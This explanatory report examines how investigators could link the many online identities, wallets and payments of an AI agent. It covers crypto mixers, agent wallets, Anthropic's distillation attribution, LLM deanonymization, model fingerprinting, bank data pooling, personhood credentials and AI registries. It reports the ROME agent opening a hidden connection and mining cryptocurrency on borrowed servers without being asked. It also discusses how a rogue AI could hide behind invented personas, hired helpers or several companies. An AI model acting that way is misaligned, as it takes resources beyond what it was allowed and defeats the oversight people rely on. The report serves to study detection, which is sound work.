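Mixers make funds harder to trace, but not always impossible. If 100 people put in equal sums and take them out again later, the ledger alone leaves 100 possible sources for each withdrawal, though amounts and timing often narrow this down. People can also mix funds without an operator by signing one joint payment. The first rule then wrongly assigns all their addresses to one holder, so tracing companies try to recognise these payments and leave them out. Privacy coins hide the sender, the recipient or the amount on the ledger itself, so neither rule has the data it needs. Investigators then depend on what happens before the money goes in and after it comes out.

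Sanctions have had limited effect on determined users. One Ethereum mixer processed more than $2 billion while under US sanctions from August 2022 to March 2025, and attackers used it in 47 of 60 thefts and other security incidents in that period. American law does not ban mixers as such. L33tz and Baydakova report that the judges in the Sterlingov appeal accepted this in principle, but suggested that once a mixer's purpose is laundering, even a lawful customer's deposit helps hide criminal ones.

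The United States has recently dropped several plans to collect more information about payments, though exchanges must still check their own customers. On 5 October 2026, FinCEN (2026) withdrew a proposal to require records, verification and reports for certain payments involving "unhosted" wallets, meaning wallets whose owners hold their own keys. It also withdrew a proposal to impose special measures on mixing. In November, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*, it dropped a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border payments and to apply the requirement to cryptocurrency.

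The European Union, by contrast, is tightening its rules. Since the end of 2024, cryptocurrency businesses there have had to send information about the payer and the recipient with every transfer they make to one another, however small. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a wallet held outside any such business and says the wallet is their own, the business must verify that claim. From 10 July 2027, the regulation that introduces a common definition of beneficial owners will also forbid banks and cryptocurrency businesses from keeping anonymous accounts, or accounts that let customers conceal transactions, including through privacy coins.

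These limits apply to businesses, so they don't stop anyone from generating a key and holding coins directly. An AI that did so would not be any firm's customer, but the EU rules would change how often it had to explain itself when its money reached a firm.

### Wallets for AI agents

Software companies now offer wallets built for AI agents. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026) describes toolkits that let an agent create wallets, send tokens and publish smart contracts, which are programs on the ledger that hold money and pay it out when set conditions are met. In the best-known case, people gave an agent called Terminal of Truths a wallet containing a joke token. The agent promoted the token online until its holding was worth more than $1 million.

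Agents can also pay for things without a person approving the purchase. Under an open standard called x402, an agent asks a website for data and the site replies with a price. The agent signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin (a token that tracks the dollar), and repeats the request with the payment attached. The site checks the payment and sends the data. Neither side needs to open an account with the other.

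Marino and Juels argue that this combination creates new dangers. No bank can stop a payment, and payments on the ledger can't be reversed. Addresses carry no names, so it may be hard to trace harm to a particular agent, or even to tell that an agent was responsible. They imagine a rogue AI that builds up funds through routine trading and looks like any other trader until it is too late. Smart contracts could also help it hire people. North Korea's recruits have to trust a stranger to pay them, but with a smart contract, a helper can see that the money is already committed and will arrive when the work is done.

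The strongest objection to the idea that crypto wallets could hide one AI behind many actions is that a public ledger often makes the user easier to trace. If an agent makes 500 small purchases from one wallet, all 500 appear on the ledger. A seller who knows what the agent bought in one of them can look up the other 499 and often work out who the other sellers are. The agent could use a new wallet for each purchase, but each wallet has to be funded, and the deposits are public too. If a company hosts the wallets, it may also have a record of the developer who set them up.

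The companies that issue the major stablecoins can freeze tokens at any address, so they can stop payments in those coins. Marino and Juels suggest that these companies could require evidence of human approval, such as a fingerprint or face scan on a phone, before an unusual payment goes through. They also recommend spending limits and monitoring for patterns typical of software. Such monitoring might show that an AI was behind a wallet, but not which AI.

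### ROME

In one documented case, an experimental AI agent called ROME tried to obtain cryptocurrency without being asked. Researchers connected with the Chinese company Alibaba were training it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and learns from what succeeds. Their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), says that one morning the company's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. These included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn new coins by doing calculations for a network.

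The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with the agent's training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code and using tools. The agent had opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba server to an outside machine and diverted some of the processors meant for its training to mining cryptocurrency, though none of its tasks called for either. The researchers describe the behaviour as a side effect of training an agent to use tools freely.

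This is weak evidence of a hidden plan. The researchers do not report that ROME kept a wallet of its own or spent any money, and a model that tries many actions in training will sometimes hit on strange ones. But it shows that an agent can take the first step, using somebody else's computers to make money, without being told to. Mining also gives a tracer less to start from than a purchase at an exchange, because newly created coins have no earlier holder. As in the UK test of July 2026, the agent was exposed by unusual traffic on its operator's network and a later comparison with its own logs, without any help from the ledger.

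### What an agent still has to buy

METR's tests of whether a model could survive on its own have included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, which is among the easier steps. Buying goods and services with the money is harder, though an agent can pay for data, small online services and some freelance work directly in cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels add that growing acceptance of stablecoins may reduce the need to convert them into ordinary money.

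For many of the purchases that matter most to a dangerous project, sellers want more than payment. Sellers of specialised chips deal mainly with known companies. A large cloud provider may accept an ordinary card for a small job but ask who the customer is before it rents out thousands of processors. Suppliers of hazardous chemicals or biological materials commonly want to know which institution will use them, and they need a delivery address. An exchange that pays out dollars needs a verified customer and a bank account to send the money to.

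In the laboratory example, the AI could pay the contractor from a wallet that no exchange has on record. To pay the cloud provider and the supplier, it has to move money from the wallet into an exchange account in somebody's name. That transfer leaves one record on the public ledger and another in the exchange's files, and either could lead an investigator to the other.

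## Linking online accounts by traffic, payments and writing

A bank or an exchange mostly sees an identity's payments. Online services also see when an account is active, which machines it connects from and what it writes. In the laboratory example, the AI leaves such records with the cloud provider and the service that carries its messages to the contractor. Two publications from February 2026 show that these records can be used to link accounts. Anthropic linked thousands of accounts on its own service, mainly through their traffic and payments, and a group of researchers linked accounts using only what people had written.

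### The 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that together had more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, attributed the accounts to three Chinese AI developers: MiniMax (more than 13 million exchanges), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). Anthropic says all three were training their own models on Claude's answers. Developers commonly and legitimately use this technique, called distillation, on their own models, but Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to copy Claude's abilities this way.

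Anthropic used several kinds of evidence. Each of them could also have an explanation that does not involve a common author.

| Evidence | Where Anthropic reports it | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment methods | DeepSeek | One employer paying for many staff |
| Synchronised activity | DeepSeek | Unrelated programs set to run on the hour |
| Technical details that matched named staff | DeepSeek, Moonshot | An employee's private project |
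| Timing that fitted a public product plan | MiniMax | Coincidence, since AI companies release models often |
| Near-identical prompts | All three | A template that many people copied |
| Sightings by other companies | Some campaigns | The same reseller serving different customers |

A shared payment card can link accounts without revealing who runs them. Anthropic identified the people behind the accounts largely from metadata, the technical details that software sends with a request. It says metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it does not say which details it used.

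Anthropic thinks DeepSeek was spreading one job across many accounts to get more done and avoid detection, and the synchronised timing may have been a side effect. When one operator divides up a job, the parts tend to start, stop and change direction together. MiniMax, for instance, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, so the switch is stronger evidence of a link when it occurs across a large group of accounts that already have other things in common than when a single account makes it.

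### Why a single request looked harmless

Anthropic's example of the kind of prompt it saw asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights based on real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Any business might send that. According to Anthropic, the campaign stood out because variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The volume was less conspicuous, since 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

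A company can therefore be almost certain that a campaign exists without being sure which accounts belong to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 2 million customers and that in a normal week 1 in 10,000 of them, or about 200, sends a prompt of a certain form. If 700 accounts send it one week, chance can't explain the extra 500. But about 200 of the 700 still belong to honest customers, so if the company banned all 700, nearly three in ten of the bans would be wrong.

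As in the search for North Korean workers, requiring a second sign, such as a shared payment card, would clear most honest accounts, but it would also miss coordinated accounts that paid separately.

Invented people can be just as hard to detect from a single exchange. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a network of fake dating apps on which Claude wrote as thousands of invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operators' instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and nobody could have seen the deception from one exchange alone. The operators paid real people to do what Claude could not, such as live video calls and social media follows, and mixed about one real profile in with every three invented ones.

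This scheme closely resembles an AI running many identities and hiring people to do what it can't, except that humans designed the scheme and took the money. The company that runs the model may be able to see what every persona writes, as with the transcripts in the UK test.

### One network with more than 20,000 accounts

The three developers accessed Claude through resellers, which hold many accounts, spread their customers' requests across them and replace any that Anthropic bans. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic does not say how many of these accounts are among the 24,000.

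When a reseller runs the accounts, one account may carry requests from several customers, and one customer's requests may be scattered over thousands of accounts. Investigators therefore can't make the usual assumption that each account has one author. Shared cards and machines lead them to the reseller, much as laptops hosted for North Korean workers lead to the host. To find the author, they have to sort individual requests, which contain much less information than whole accounts.

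In one example from the September report, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and found that some of the accounts involved had also carried requests from DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi. Linking everything that shared an account would have merged three companies into one.

Alibaba's requests came through two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Such a move is easy for whoever controls the accounts, but it may reveal that the two groups are linked, because one stops sending requests just as the other takes up the same work. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before acting, instead of banning accounts one at a time.

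Spreading requests across many accounts makes each account look ordinary. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, used only 273 accounts for about 770,000 exchanges in ten days, or roughly 280 per account per day. A limit on daily use might catch Zhipu's accounts but would not affect Moonshot's.

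Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax set up a shell company to run its own reselling service. The company has no obvious connection to MiniMax and offers only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax built the service to collect conversations with American models. The choice of models is weak evidence by itself, because people in China who cannot buy American models directly are an obvious market for such a service. Anthropic does not explain how it connected the shell company to MiniMax.

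An AI with a small project would be harder to find by these methods than any of these companies. Distillation needs huge numbers of similar requests, whereas the AI in the laboratory example might need one cloud account and a few dozen messages that don't resemble each other. Payments are the evidence most likely to still link the AI's identities, since it would need a separate source of money for each one to keep them from being linked.

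### How far to trust the attribution

The attribution to the three companies is Anthropic's own. Anthropic has published totals and described its evidence, but it has not released the underlying records, and VentureBeat points out that it did not name the industry partners it says saw the same activity. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the companies it accuses and used the February report to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, which it had long supported. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports that many commentators were unsympathetic, partly because Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a claim that it had downloaded pirated books. The settlement has no bearing on who controlled the accounts, though the charge of hypocrisy may be fair. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against the three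 companies, so no court had tested the evidence.

None of the three had responded publicly or answered requests for comment when TechInformed reported the story. In July 2026, Chinese officials responded to a different accusation, that Moonshot had distilled American models to build its new model, Kimi K3. The Chinese embassy in Washington called that claim "entirely unfounded", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Chinese Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the American accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some researchers also saw no evidence for the Kimi K3 claim. None of these replies addresses the shared cards, the timing or the metadata that Anthropic described in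 February.

Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency later named the same three companies and three others in a joint September warning about distillation. The warning makes the general accusation more credible, but it does not show that Anthropic linked each of the 24,000 accounts to the right company.

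Anthropic's finding that many of the accounts belonged together is probably more reliable than its naming of the companies. A large group of accounts that share payment cards, timing and prompts is hard to explain without a common operator. Identifying that operator depends more on metadata that outsiders have not seen and that someone could in principle fake.

### Linking people by what they write

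Payment and traffic records are usually available only to the service that holds them, but anyone can read public posts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could use such posts to find the person behind a pseudonym, or to link two pseudonyms of one person. Researchers did something similar in 2008, when they matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix with public ratings on IMDb. That method needed structured data, such as a film, a score and a date. Ordinary conversation isn't structured this way, so until recently a skilled person had to read it to find matches.

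Lermen and colleagues' method has four stages.

1. **Extract.** A language model reads everything an account has posted and summarises what might identify its owner, such as a city, a profession, an unusual hobby or a habit of writing.
2. **Search.** Software turns each summary into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then picks out the candidates closest to the target, up to 100 of them.
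3. **Reason.** A language model compares the target with this shortlist and either chooses the best match or declines to choose. In some tests, a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** The model gives each match a confidence score, and the user discards matches below a chosen threshold. A high threshold gives fewer false links but misses more true ones.

Like blocking in ordinary record matching, the search stage narrows the candidates and can lose true matches. In one test, a shortlist of 15 left out the true match about 20% of the time.

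To measure success, the researchers needed accounts whose owners they already knew. One test used 987 people whose accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, linked to their profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. The researchers removed the link, the name and other direct identifiers, then tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 others. In two further tests, they split individual Reddit users' comments into two parts and treated the parts as separate accounts. The table gives the share of true matches found (recall) when 99% of the proposed matches were correct (99% precision).

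| Test | Candidates | Older method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Reddit comments before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | close to 0% | about a third |
| Film opinions in different Reddit communities | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |

Most of the improvement in the LinkedIn test came from the reasoning stage. Embedding search alone found only 4.4% of the true links at that precision.

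The film test was much harder because the method could use only people's opinions of films, and the two parts of nearly half the users' comments shared just one film. At 99% precision, the method linked 1.2% of those users, compared with 17% of those who had ten or more films in common. Two accounts are therefore much easier to link when they reveal more about the same subjects.

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave an AI agent a description of each of 338 Hacker News users and let it search the web, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. It correctly named 226 of them and named the wrong person 25 times, a precision of 90%. The researchers also tested the agent on 33 scientists who had been promised some anonymity and whose partly redacted interviews Anthropic had published. It appeared to identify 9 of them, but the researchers had to judge these matches by hand and could not be certain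 of them.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work on people trying to stay hidden. Someone who links their forum account to a LinkedIn profile has little reason to be careful about what they post on the forum, and two halves of one account are likely to be more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps apart. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The models may also have seen some of the posts in training, but having them reason more improved the results, which suggests that memory does not explain all of them.

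### Larger pools and rarer matches

Searching among more people is harder because more strangers will resemble the target by chance. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Across all the pool sizes tested, it fell by roughly nine percentage points for each tenfold increase. If that trend continued, recall would be about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, but nobody has tested pools of that size. The 45.1% recall at the stricter 99% precision also seems sensitive to the details of the test, since a separate run with the same number of candidates gave 33%.

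It matters even more how often there is anything to find. In the main tests, every target had a true match among the candidates. In real life, most accounts on one site have no counterpart on another, so a method has to know when to give no answer. Lermen and colleagues express this as a formula, in which π is the share of targets that have a match:

Precision = π × T / (π × T + π × W + (1 − π) × F)

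When a match exists, T is the chance of finding it and W is the chance of choosing a wrong one. F is the chance of naming somebody when there is no match. As π shrinks, F comes to dominate the result.

The researchers report that even if only 1 target in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find at least 9% of the true links at 90% precision. Their data can't fully support this claim. The formula gives that precision only if F, the error rate on targets without a match, is about one in a million, but they measured F on only about 5,000 such targets. Even if the method made no mistakes on those 5,000, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,700, which would reduce precision to about 1.5%. The method may be as good as they say, but confirming it would take millions of test cases.

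### An invented person has no past to leak

Lermen and colleagues' method works because people unintentionally reveal true details about themselves. Someone mentions a city in one comment, a job in another and a child's illness a year later, and few other people share all three. An AI has no city, job or child. If it invents them, they match no real person, and a good method should return no match. If the invented details resemble a real person's life, or the AI copied them from one, the method might wrongly identify that person.

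To link two of the AI's identities to each other, an investigator only needs to see the same biographical details in both, even if those details are false. An AI that writes a separate life story for each identity and checks it before every message would leave few matching details. It might still repeat an invented detail by accident, just as whoever made the two fake electricity bills in the Huntress case used the same misspelt template for both. Nobody has tested Lermen and colleagues' method on accounts run by an AI, and the researchers removed likely bots from part of their data.

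A shared aim can also link identities, as it did in the UK test of July 2026. But the identities in the laboratory example may write about entirely different subjects, and the film test suggests that language models find very little when the overlap is small.

An AI could also leave investigators less text to compare, because it could write only what its project needed. The Reddit users in the test with the one-year gap had each written at least 200 comments, because people on forums write for pleasure.

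### Recognising which model wrote a text

An AI's writing may still show which model produced it. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a program trained to tell apart answers written by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the difference between the models' answers lay in word choice. *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Bitton, Bitton and Nisan, 2025) reports that such patterns persist even when a model is told to write in a different style.

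The second study also shows that the method can attribute text to the wrong developer. Its program was trained to recognise four families of models. When given texts by a DeepSeek model that it had not been trained on, it attributed about 74% of them to OpenAI. Models trained on similar material, or on each other's answers, may write alike.

Even if the model behind an account's posts could be identified with certainty, it would be one that millions of people use. If five models were equally popular among people who let an AI write their posts, two unrelated accounts of this kind would use the same model one time in five, so a match could multiply the odds of a common author by at most five. If half of all such accounts used one model, a match on that model could at most double the odds. In the earlier example of two companies, a matching telephone number multiplied the odds by 50,000.

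A difference in models also doesn't show that the authors are different. The people who ran the fake dating apps used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for short suggested replies and images. An AI could similarly use a different model to write for each of its identities.

If a developer had never released a model, finding that model's style in the posts of two supposedly unconnected strangers would be strong evidence of a link, because only a few people and systems would have access to it. Outsiders would have no samples to compare, so the developer would probably have to do the checking.

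### Rewriting text to hide its author

Researchers who study authorship have traditionally looked at style, such as how often a person uses small words like "of" and "but", and tried to ignore the topic. A long-running contest series tests this approach on collections of about 100 authors. Lermen and colleagues rely mainly on what people say, and they suggest that combining the two approaches might work better than using either alone.

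Changing the style of a text therefore gives a person limited protection. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research which found that language models can remove identifying information from a text and keep it useful. They also cite studies which found that the remaining details often still revealed personal facts after software had removed names and other obvious identifiers. If a nurse in a small town has a model rewrite every post, the posts may still reveal the nurse's job and town.

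If an AI has invented its biography, its writing style is one of the few things it still has to hide, and rewriting the text does not reliably hide it. Sun and colleagues found that their program could still recognise the original model much more often than chance after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the text. But this would only reveal which model the AI was using, so the AI may have little reason to care.

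### The cost to people who use pseudonyms honestly

A method that depends on true biographical details works best on real people. Lermen and colleagues say it could expose activists, abuse survivors and whistleblowers, among others. They warn that governments could use it against dissidents, and that criminals could use it to tailor scams. Using it this way requires no secret data or unusual skill. Many of the people at risk posted years ago, when identifying them would have taken an investigator hours, and others may already have copied their posts.

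For people who keep a second account for private reasons, such as to discuss an illness, a correct link can do as much harm as a wrong one. Suppose a site with a million users searches for hidden multiple accounts. 50,000 of the users have a private second account, and one AI runs 100 accounts. A tool with 45% recall would correctly link the accounts of about 22,500 people who had done nothing wrong. It would probably find less than 45% of the AI's accounts, because they reveal less. The tool's precision could still be close to perfect, since all 22,500 of those links are correct.

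Lermen and colleagues recommend that websites limit how quickly anyone can download users' posts, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. They doubt that AI companies can stop people from using models to link accounts, because the method consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which are ordinary tasks.

A service looking for an AI's accounts would do better to start with payments and machines, which are harder to fake than a life story and can be compared without reading anyone's posts. But this approach can hurt innocent people too. Anthropic says resellers often use stolen cards and the stolen credentials of real customers, so a card shared by several accounts may belong to a victim of theft. It also says it can now require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, and that it bans accounts that fail to do so. An honest customer who needs to stay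 anonymous could lose access, while an AI that had hired someone to pass the check would keep its account.

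## Proposals to pool records or limit identities

Anthropic could compare thousands of accounts because they were all on its own service. No single firm could do the same for the laboratory project, whose records are split among a cloud provider, a supplier, a bank and a contractor. Some proposals would therefore let institutions pool their records. Others would limit how many identities one actor can hold, or require AI agents to identify themselves.

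### Project Aurora

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, has tested how much pooling records would help banks find money launderers. Real payment records are hard to obtain for an experiment, so the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) used artificial ones. A program created relationships among 155,250 fictional people and businesses in six countries, such as who worked for whom and who shopped where, and made them customers of 29 financial institutions. It then simulated two months of payments among them.

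The team added laundering schemes to the legitimate payments. In a typical scheme, money left one account, spread through layers of accounts at several banks and came back together in one account, with a small cut taken out at each layer. In other schemes, launderers deposited cash in sums just below the threshold at which a bank must report it.

Several detection programs then searched for the launderers, first with each institution's records alone, then with all the records from one country, and finally with those from all six countries. One program used fixed rules, as many banks do, and the others used machine learning. The best of them, a graph neural network, learns from the pattern of payments between accounts as well as from each account's own activity.

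The fixed rules found at most 25% of the launderers when each institution worked alone, while the graph neural network found about 80% when it had all six countries' records. BIS highlights that pooling records across borders found three times as many launderers and raised 80% fewer false alarms.

Much of that gain came from replacing the rules with machine learning, which a bank can do without sharing records. Machine learning at single institutions found more than twice as many launderers as the rules did. Pooling records then raised the share of launderers found from a little over half to about 80%, at most a 1.6-fold increase. Pooling had a larger effect on false alarms. For every 100 that the rules raised, machine learning raised about 60 at single institutions, 25 with one country's records and 20 with all six countries' records.

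The team also tested ways to pool records without exposing customers. In one, banks encrypted sensitive details before sending their records to a central system, which could still analyse them. In another, called federated learning, each bank trained a shared model on its own customers' records and passed on only the changes to the model. Federated learning between individual banks found twice as many launderers as the rules did, but each bank could still see only its own part of a scheme. The method can help every bank recognise a suspicious account, but it can't show that accounts at two different banks belong together, which is a serious limit for anyone trying to find out whether one AI is behind them.

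Aurora's percentages may not hold at real banks. The team built the schemes from known techniques, made every record complete and in the same format, and assumed that launderers' habits stay the same. In practice, launderers change their methods when the old ones stop working, and banks seldom know for certain which past customers were laundering money.

Even with every bank's records, a model trained on Aurora's schemes would probably not flag the laboratory company, because its few ordinary purchases look nothing like those schemes.

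BIS began a second phase of *Project Aurora* in 2025, which is meant to lead to real-world trials. On the BIS Innovation Hub's web page for the project, last updated in July 2025, BIS invited case studies for a workshop that October but gave no results from the new phase. AMLP Forum describes a separate trial by the payment-messaging network Swift and 13 banks, which let the banks check intelligence about suspicious accounts in real time. That trial also used test transactions.

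### Smaller gains in a second experiment

The operator of a payment system, the network that carries payments between banks, already sees transactions from all of the system's members. *Project Hertha*, by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, tested whether such an operator could help banks find illicit accounts. It used British statistics to simulate a year of payments among 1.8 million accounts at eight banks.

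Each program could flag 1% of accounts. Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts, and the payment system alone found 39%. When the banks also used the payment system's findings, they found about 49%, a relative improvement of 12%. The improvement was 26% for types of scheme that the programs had not seen in training.

These gains are much smaller than Aurora's headline figure, probably in part because the banks in the comparison were already using good models. Hertha is therefore a better guide to how much a modern bank would gain from a wider view of transactions, although it covered only one country.

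Hertha's figures also suggest how many innocent people such a system would flag. About 1% of the simulated accounts, or 18,000, were illicit, and the programs flagged the same number of accounts. With the payment system's help, the banks would catch about 8,900 illicit accounts, miss about 9,100 and flag about 9,100 innocent ones. An investigator could use such a list, but if a bank closed every account on it, about half of the closures would be mistakes.

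Hertha did not simulate business accounts, so it says little about how well the method would work on shell companies.

### What banks may tell one another

Aurora pooled everybody's payments. The law generally allows banks to share much less than that.

In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks and other financial firms share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. The firms must first register with FinCEN, and the law then shields them from lawsuits over what they share. In the TD Bank case, the bank that had closed the jewellery companies' accounts could have told TD Bank why, if both had registered. But sharing is voluntary, and that bank would have had to know where its former customers had gone. Even then, it could not have revealed whether it had filed a suspicious activity report.

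Singapore opened a shared platform called COSMIC in April 2024 with six large banks. A bank may use it to ask another bank about a customer, send information or warn all the members, but only if the customer's behaviour shows enough warning signs. One of the three kinds of risk it covers is the misuse of companies, so it is aimed partly at shell companies.

A European Union regulation that takes effect in July 2027 will let banks and other regulated firms form partnerships to share information. Supervisors must check a partnership's safeguards before it starts work. Its members may share details only about customers who present a higher risk, or whose risk they can't judge without more information. They must also make their own assessment of what they receive before acting against a customer. These rules leave little room for pooling on Aurora's scale. Several Dutch banks had formed a company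 to monitor their combined transactions, but in 2024 they decided to scale it back, largely because of the new limits.

All three systems are mainly for sharing information about customers who have already attracted attention. The laboratory company would have given its bank no reason to ask anyone about it.

These schemes also connect banks only with other banks and similar regulated firms, so they would not let the laboratory company's bank compare its records with those of the supplier, the cloud provider and whoever employs the contractor. Police can collect records from all four with court orders, but they first need a reason to investigate.

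A version of Aurora that covered several industries would be harder to build as well as harder to permit. Banks record payments in much the same way, whereas a cloud provider's log of computing jobs and a supplier's list of deliveries may have nothing in common except a payment card. The system would also have to compare many more unrelated pairs of records, which would create many more chances to link strangers by mistake.

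### One credential per person

A website could try to stop one author from opening many accounts, instead of looking for links between identities. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing who they are.

1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government office. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person and has not already received a credential from it. At least part of this check happens offline, for example in person or with a physical document.
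2. The person stores the credential on a phone or computer, and the issuer keeps as little information about them as possible.
3. When the person opens an account, the website asks for proof of personhood. The person's device replies with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows they hold a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. The device also gives the website a pseudonym, which is always the same for that person on that website. The website can therefore notice if the person tries to open a second account or comes back after a ban. Every other website gets a different pseudonym.
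5. The credential expires, or the holder has to confirm from time to time that they still have it, which makes stolen and borrowed credentials less useful.

One basic requirement for Adler and colleagues is that nobody can connect a person's pseudonyms on two websites, even if both websites and the issuer compare all their records. Another is the limit of one credential per person.

The issuer is the central authority that Douceur thought a network would need to prevent Sybil attacks. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, so that people have a choice and no single institution has too much power. This loosens the limit, because each issuer could give the same person a credential. If a website accepted credentials from five issuers and did not check for overlap, one person could open five accounts.

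The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break advanced cryptography, as was the case in 2024. An AI can get around the first limit by hiring someone. The second limit will need regular rechecking as AI gets better at mathematics.

If GitHub had required a personhood credential for every account, the attack in the UK test of July 2026 would have been harder, because the agent would have needed one person's credential to submit its malicious code and another's to endorse it. Such credentials would help much less against the laboratory project, which needs only one account with each firm. The table compares these two situations for an author who wants 20 accounts, assuming a single issuer.

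| Required to sign up | 20 accounts on one website | One account on each of 20 websites |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 sign-ups | 20 sign-ups |
| Passport | 20 people or forgeries | 1 person, whose passport number links the accounts |
| Personhood credential | 20 people | 1 person, and the credential does not link the accounts |

Adler and colleagues suggest that some services could accept a personhood credential in place of an identity check. This would protect honest customers' privacy, but investigators could no longer link accounts by a shared passport number. They could still look for a shared payment card, device or delivery address.

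People can also lend their credentials. The lender gives up their own account on any website where the borrower uses the credential, and if the website bans the borrower, it bans the lender too. This might deter people from lending access to a social network they use every day, but it would hardly deter them from lending access to a cloud provider they had never heard of. Regular renewal would not stop a willing lender either, because the lender could renew the credential in person, much as two of the Americans who hosted laptops for North Korean workers took drug tests for them.

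### Registering AI agents

Another approach is to make AI agents identify themselves. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law will often have no way to identify which AI did something. One agent may create dozens of copies of itself, consult other companies' models and shut the copies down when the job is done. The law first needs a way to connect each action to a responsible human. It also needs a way to sort AI systems into units with stable aims, so that a penalty falls on the system that made the decision.

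One proposal is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans own and AI systems run. A public registry would list each A-corp with a public key, a number that anyone can use to check the A-corp's digital signature. Only the AI that manages the A-corp would have the matching private key. That AI could give other AI systems limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. A seller would check the signature and the permission against the registry in a fraction of a second, and an investigator could later trace a purchase to the A-corp and its owner.

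Arbel and colleagues expect each A-corp to become a single unit with consistent aims. The A-corp holds the money and computing power its manager needs, so the manager has good reason to share control only with AI systems that have the same goals. A-corps that share control carelessly would lose their assets and fail.

Registration could connect records from different industries, which neither the banks' systems nor personhood credentials would do. If the laboratory AI used one A-corp for everything, the records of the cloud provider, the supplier and the bank would all contain the same registration number. An investigator who found the number in one firm's records could ask the other firms to search for it.

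But an AI with a hidden aim would have good reason to use several A-corps. Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding each one costs money, and that splitting up an organisation makes it harder to run. They point out that the telephone company AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that every copy of an AI would get its own company, but the laboratory project needs only three. In the Substack essay *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, soniafpearson also doubts the answer, because an agent acting alone may have no internal operations to disrupt.

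An example from Arbel and colleagues shows how several A-corps could make an AI harder for the law to deter. The twins Anna and Betty are both happy as long as either gets what she wants. If Betty commits a crime, Anna will gladly confess to it, or transfer her own money to Betty so that no court can seize it. The law can deter them only by treating them as one person. Copies of an AI that ran three A-corps for a shared aim would behave like these twins, but the registry would list three unrelated companies.

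The owners' names might reveal that one AI is behind several A-corps. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), a summary of the proposal, says that founders would have to disclose an A-corp's beneficial owners and that any change of ownership would go on the public record. However, an AI could hire a different nominee to own each A-corp, as it could under Knobel's proposal for a liable human behind every company. Arbel and colleagues cite the Corporate Transparency Act as an example of owner disclosure, but American companies no longer have to report under it.

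### Refusing agents that don't register

Arbel and colleagues would require agents to register and businesses to check their registration, and might make a business that failed to check share liability for any harm. They don't expect voluntary registration to be enough, because some agents would lie about who they are, some sellers would prefer not to know, and strangers whom an AI harms by accident don't choose to deal with it.

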